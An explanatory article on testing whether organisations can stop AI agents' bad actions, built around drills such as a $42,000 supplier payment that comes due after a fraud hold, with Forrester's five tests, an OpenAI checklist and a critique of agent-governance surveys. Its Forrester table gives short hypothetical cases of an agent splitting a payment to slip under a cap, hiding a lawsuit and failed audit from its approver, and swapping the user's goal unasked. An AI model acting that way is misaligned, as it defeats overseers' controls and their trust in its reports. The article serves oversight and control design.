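An organisation can find out how many bad plans get past its checks by planting some in its own systems. If it plants ten and its staff and software stop seven, three got through.

An organisation can test whether anyone holds this duty by running a drill, in which it creates a bad plan and watches what happens. Most organisations rely on weaker evidence, such as a chart that names who will answer for an agent, or a control, such as a payment limit or a hold button, that lets someone block certain actions. An insurer may have both and still pay a $4,800 claim it should have held, because the claims manager named on the chart has no login for the software with the hold button. A drill would reveal the missing login.

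Drills seem to be rare. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people in those and related fields (*Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy*, 2026). Only 12% said their organisation has a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tests it regularly, while 39% didn't know whether they had such a process. Shutting down a system is also an easier test than stopping one bad payment while the sound ones continue.

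### Four questions about a $42,000 payment

Muro's *After ‘Allow’* describes a case that would make a good drill. A procurement agent prepares a $42,000 payment to a supplier. The invoice matches the purchase order, the company has verified the supplier's bank account, and the amount is within the agent's authority, so the policy software allows the payment. Three minutes later, someone places the supplier under fraud review, two minutes before the payment is due to go out.

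Muro proposes four questions for such cases: what the approval was based on, whether it still holds, whether any changes are relevant, and what happens to the payment. The questions are meant for software architects, who can't answer most of them alone.

The basis for a payment is whatever had to be true for the company to allow it, such as an active contract, a matched invoice and a clean compliance record. The business owner of the payments process has to list these conditions, and compliance staff should add any that the law requires. An engineer working from the payment form alone might leave out fraud status if another department keeps it in a separate system.

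Continuity concerns which of those conditions must still hold when the company pays. A manager's approval of the purchase order may need to be valid only once, but the supplier must still be free of suspicion at the time of payment. The business owner should decide this too, with advice from compliance. The operating team must then make the software check the current value of each condition that has to last, immediately before it pays.

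Even a small change matters if the approval depended on what changed. The supplier could move its headquarters, replace its chief executive and rebrand without affecting the payment, as long as its legal entity, contract and bank account stayed the same. But the approval depended on a fraud flag being false, so changing that flag to true matters. Fraud staff have to explain what each status means, since "under review" could refer to a serious suspicion or a routine annual check. The business owner decides which statuses should stop a payment, and the operating team connects the two systems.

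Disposition is what happens to the payment when a condition is false or nobody can tell whether it is true. If the fraud system is down when the payment is due, the company could pay, check again, hold the payment, refuse it or refer it to a person. Muro wants the company to choose beforehand instead of leaving the choice to the agent. The business owner should make this choice, as with other trade-offs between late and wrong payments. The company also has to name someone who can release a held payment. After a fraud alert, that would probably be a member of the fraud team.

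Muro compares this with permits to work, which industrial sites use to control hazardous jobs. The UK's Health and Safety Executive says in its guidance that issuing a permit doesn't make a job safe. If conditions change, the site may have to withdraw the permit, review the situation and issue a new one. The comparison is useful because a site can withdraw a permit only if somebody has the authority to do so. The four questions are a sensible way to find gaps, but Muro reports no trial of them, so they aren't proven to stop bad payments.

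### Forrester's five tests

Muro's payment is a single step with a stale approval. Forrester proposes five tests that mostly concern the other failure, in which an agent follows every rule and still produces a result that the company didn't want:

| Test | How an agent could fail it | What passing requires |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The policy caps each transaction at $1,000, so the agent makes a $5,000 payment as five transfers | Software that adds up related transfers, and a business owner who has explained what the cap is for |
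| Aggregation | The agent opens 200 customer records one at a time and compiles a database that no individual user may export | A running count of what the agent has collected, and a limit from whoever is responsible for the customer data |
| Cross-agent effects | The company allows one message per customer per day, but five agents for different products each send one | A shared record for each customer, and someone with authority over all five agents |
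| Integrity of oversight | The agent recommends a vendor for its price, speed and existing relationship, but omits a lawsuit and a failed quality audit | A list of facts that the approver must see, with evidence from company records instead of the agent's summary |
| Preservation of the goal | A user asks for the cheapest compliant cloud host, and the agent recommends one that costs 40% more but deploys faster | A comparison with the original request, and the user's agreement to any new goal |

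Software can pass the intent test without understanding the agent's plan. Forrester describes a design that ties each payment to an invoice number and allows only one payment per invoice, so an agent can't pay the same invoice in five parts. But some suppliers bill in instalments, so accounts staff would have to identify the exceptions.

The cross-agent test is particularly good at showing where nobody holds the duty. Each product manager can truthfully say that their own agent sent only one message, and none of them can tell the other four agents to wait. A marketing director might be able to, but only if told that the agents are competing for the same customers.

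In the vendor example, the procurement manager's approval is reasonable given what the agent presented. A company should therefore score this test by whether the manager learned of the lawsuit and the failed audit, since replacing a manager who didn't know about them would not help.

The agent fails because it changed the goal without asking. Its recommendation of the more expensive cloud host might still be a good one, since a faster move could save money elsewhere. But only the person who made the request, or someone who can speak for them, can say whether the new goal is acceptable.

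Forrester believes current products don't solve these five cases and advises companies to assess their own controls against them. A company could do this in a meeting by asking which control would catch each failure. It would learn more by running the cases in a test environment, because people tend to describe how a control should work rather than how it does. A company that passed all five could still pay the supplier under fraud review, because none of the tests involves a fact that changes after approval.

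### What OpenAI asks security chiefs to check

The guide from OpenAI ends with a checklist for deciding which agents are ready for wider use. Several items concern ownership and stopping:

- keep an inventory that records each agent's accountable owner, its purpose, what it can reach and what it can do;
- require an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers;
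- test under realistic conditions whether the controls prevent harm and whether responders can stop the agent or revoke its access;
- make sure security teams can see who authorised a consequential action, what the agent did and what changed.

OpenAI also wants every agent in live use to have a document that names who responds to an incident and explains how to stop unsafe work and what has to happen before that work resumes. OpenAI recommends that a company run drills before it gives agents broad autonomy. One drill should involve a compromised tool, and another should involve an agent that tries to send out sensitive data.

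A company should start with the agents that can have large, irreversible effects. OpenAI's idea of a "maximum completed effect" can help it choose them. This is the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. If the procurement agent has 30 payments of $42,000 in its queue and nothing checks them again, its maximum completed effect is at least $1.26 million. A daily limit of $100,000 would reduce it to that amount.

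The checklist is mainly about security, so it could miss the fraud hold. OpenAI suggests testing with malicious instructions and inappropriate tool calls, but nobody manipulated the procurement agent, and paying suppliers is its job. A security analyst who checked who authorised the payment would find a valid approval. The company therefore needs another drill in which a business fact changes.

### A drill with one changed fact

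A short exercise can combine the three approaches:

1. Choose an action with a large maximum completed effect and make it safe to get wrong, for example by creating a dummy supplier whose bank account belongs to the company.
2. Let the agent obtain approval in the usual way.
3. Change one relevant fact in the system where staff normally record it, such as the supplier's fraud status. Don't warn anyone who might be expected to stop the payment.
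4. Let the payment come due.
5. Record who or what noticed the change, who had authority to hold the payment, how long each stage took and whether the money moved.

A person can stop the payment in time only if:

n + d + h < w

Here n is the time the person takes to notice the change, d is the time to decide what to do, h is the time for the hold to take effect, and w is the time between the change and the payment. In Muro's example, w is two minutes. If someone notices in 90 seconds, decides in a minute, and the hold takes effect 30 seconds later, it is a minute too late. In the ISACA poll, 32% of respondents believed they could halt an AI system within 60 minutes, which is 30 times the two minutes available here. Software that checks the fraud status immediately before paying avoids the problem, because the payment waits for the result.

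The organisation should also run the drill with an irrelevant change, such as a new postal address, to confirm that the payment goes out. Otherwise, software that blocked every payment would get a perfect score. In another version of the drill, the fraud system is unavailable. A harder version uses a fact that no rule covers, such as an email in which the supplier warns that someone is forging its invoices.

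The results below are invented. They illustrate how much two organisations can differ even when both have a named owner, a written approval policy and a documented way to shut the agent down.

| | Duty covered | Duty only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Who noticed the fraud hold? | The payment software, when it checked the supplier's status before paying | An accounts clerk, the next morning |
| Who had authority? | The head of payments wrote the rule, and a fraud officer on call could release the payment | The finance director, who assumed the engineers would act, while they waited for the director |
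| How long did it take? | The software held the payment at once, and the fraud officer reviewed it 14 minutes later | 17 hours |
| Did the payment stop? | Yes, and other suppliers' payments continued | No |
| New postal address | Payment goes out | Payment goes out |
| Fraud system unavailable | Payment waits for the fraud officer | Payment goes out |
| Email about forged invoices, four hours before payment | The clerk who reads it places a hold within six minutes | The clerk forwards it to three people, and the payment goes out |

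When only the address changes, an organisation where someone checks plans behaves the same as one where nobody does. Most days are like that, so a company can go for months without discovering that nobody is checking plans.

Some results are harder to score. Suppose a clerk has no authority to hold payments but phones a friend in engineering, who removes this one from the queue. The organisation should record that the payment stopped but that nobody held the duty, because another clerk might not have known whom to call. If an authorised fraud officer places a hold but it reaches the bank too late, someone holds the duty but lacks the means to carry it out.

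The organisation should also check the bank account, not just the log, to see whether the payment went through. OpenAI warns responders to distinguish an attempt that a control blocked from an action that took effect. Stopping a task doesn't necessarily revoke the agent's authority, so the drill should run long enough to see whether the agent submits the payment again by another route.

Passing one drill is weak evidence that a check is reliable. If a check fails at random with probability p, its chance of passing n drills in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a check that fails 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing 20 in a row. By the same standard, it takes about 60 consecutive passes to rule out a failure rate above 5%. The drills need to vary in their facts, amounts and time of day, because software that handles a fraud flag correctly once will probably handle the same one correctly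 every time.

Drills with human approvers also make rejection rates less ambiguous, since the organisation knows which requests should have been rejected. But the drills can include only the changes their designers think of. An experienced accounts clerk may suggest better ones than an engineer would, and internal auditors could run the drills so that the operating team doesn't assess its own work.

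### How far surveys can answer the question

Published surveys suggest that many organisations would do badly in such a drill, but they are a poor substitute for one. Rhys Campbell, security chief at the identity-software company Strata, writes in Security Boulevard's *Agentic AI Governance* (2026) that only 11% of organisations with agents in live use have fully implemented runtime enforcement of authorisation policy.

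Campbell attributes the findings to a survey in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). According to the Cloud Security Alliance, 285 IT and security professionals answered the survey online in September and October 2025. Strata paid for the project and helped write the questionnaire. The alliance's press release and summary of the findings don't include the 11% figure.

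Other numbers in Campbell's article are also doubtful. Campbell reports that nearly 70% of enterprises have agents in live use and another 23% plan to deploy them, but the alliance reports 40% in live use and 31% running pilots or tests. Campbell's numbers match those Cybersecurity Dive reported from a different survey, in which the security firm Team8 asked more than 110 security leaders about their companies' use of agents. Campbell seems to have combined the two surveys. The 11% may still be correct, but for now it is best to treat it as the sponsor's claim.

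That figure is easy to confuse with one from January 2026, when the alliance surveyed 418 IT and security professionals for Token Security, another vendor. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* reports that when an agent exceeds its scope, 38% require human approval, 24% require a log entry and only 11% block the action automatically. VentureBeat's *Agentic security* reports that about two-thirds of enterprises apply scoped permissions at runtime. These results can all be true, because limiting which tools an agent may use is much easier than fully enforcing a policy on each action. None of them shows whether anyone judges the composed plan.

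In February 2026, Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud, sponsored a survey of 300 leaders in security, fraud, identity and AI at large organisations. The survey found that 57% had no formal governance controls for agents. The security team was responsible for the risk from agents day to day in 44.7% of organisations, several groups shared responsibility in 34.7%, and the chief information officer or AI leadership was responsible in 20.3%. One respondent (0.3%) said business units were responsible.

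That doesn't mean business owners have almost no role in checking plans, because the survey included no separate group of business-unit leaders and concerned ownership of the risk from agents, which security staff might naturally regard as theirs. Strata reports a similar pattern for ownership of agents' identities, which is mainly split between security (39%) and IT (32%). Arkose gives a margin of error of 5.6 percentage points, but this covers only chance differences between samples, not the effects of who was surveyed or how a question was worded.

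A survey sponsor that sells a remedy has an incentive to ask questions that make the problem look large. ISACA, which ran its survey in February 2026, has a milder version of this conflict because it sells courses and credentials in AI audit and security.

Respondents may also be wrong about their own organisations. TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds* describes research in which 94% of 202 IT and security leaders were confident that their agents didn't have too much access, but only 33% limited agents to the access they needed. A security chief who is wrong about written permissions could easily be wrong about whether a clerk would stop a payment.

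Surveys also define incidents differently. The vendor Zenity paid for the Cloud Security Alliance's late 2025 survey, which drew 445 responses and found that 47% had experienced an incident with an agent. The alliance's Token survey found 65% a few months later. In June 2026, AAP (2026) carried a press release for an Economist Enterprise study, supported by the security company Rubrik, that put the figure at 98%. Incidents may have become more common as companies deployed more agents, but much of such a large rise in well under a year is probably due to differences in what each survey counted and whom it asked.

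Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, suggests asking whether the accountable team could see an unsafe action, trace it to an identity and an owner, and contain it before the damage spreads. Many teams would struggle with the tracing. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), only 28% of respondents to the Strata survey could reliably trace agents' actions to a person or system in every environment. This figure is self-reported, but respondents had little reason to understate their abilities. Stojan also urges caution about vendor-sponsored surveys with differing methods.

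### Whether an audit would find the gap

AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, covers part of the duty. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists requirements for written plans that say who is accountable for dealing with harmful outputs and with false outputs that cost customers money. The company must also document which changes to its AI systems need approval, assign a named lead to each and keep evidence of the approvals. This requirement covers changes to the system, such as a new model, but not changes to a supplier's fraud status.

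BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes certification as adversarial testing, in which testers try to make an agent misbehave, combined with a structured audit of policies, processes and controls. Schellman, another firm that audits against the standard, includes tests for unauthorised tool calls. These tests could catch an agent that used a payment tool without permission, but they wouldn't necessarily catch the $42,000 payment, because the company had authorised it and the approval became outdated only afterwards.

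None of these requirements appears to involve changing a fact after approval and timing the response. A company with an accountable owner, a failure plan and a well-behaved agent could get a certificate and still have nobody who would stop the payment. The company could ask the testers to add the fraud-hold drill to their adversarial tests. A customer who relies on the certificate could then ask to see what happened to the payment in the drill.
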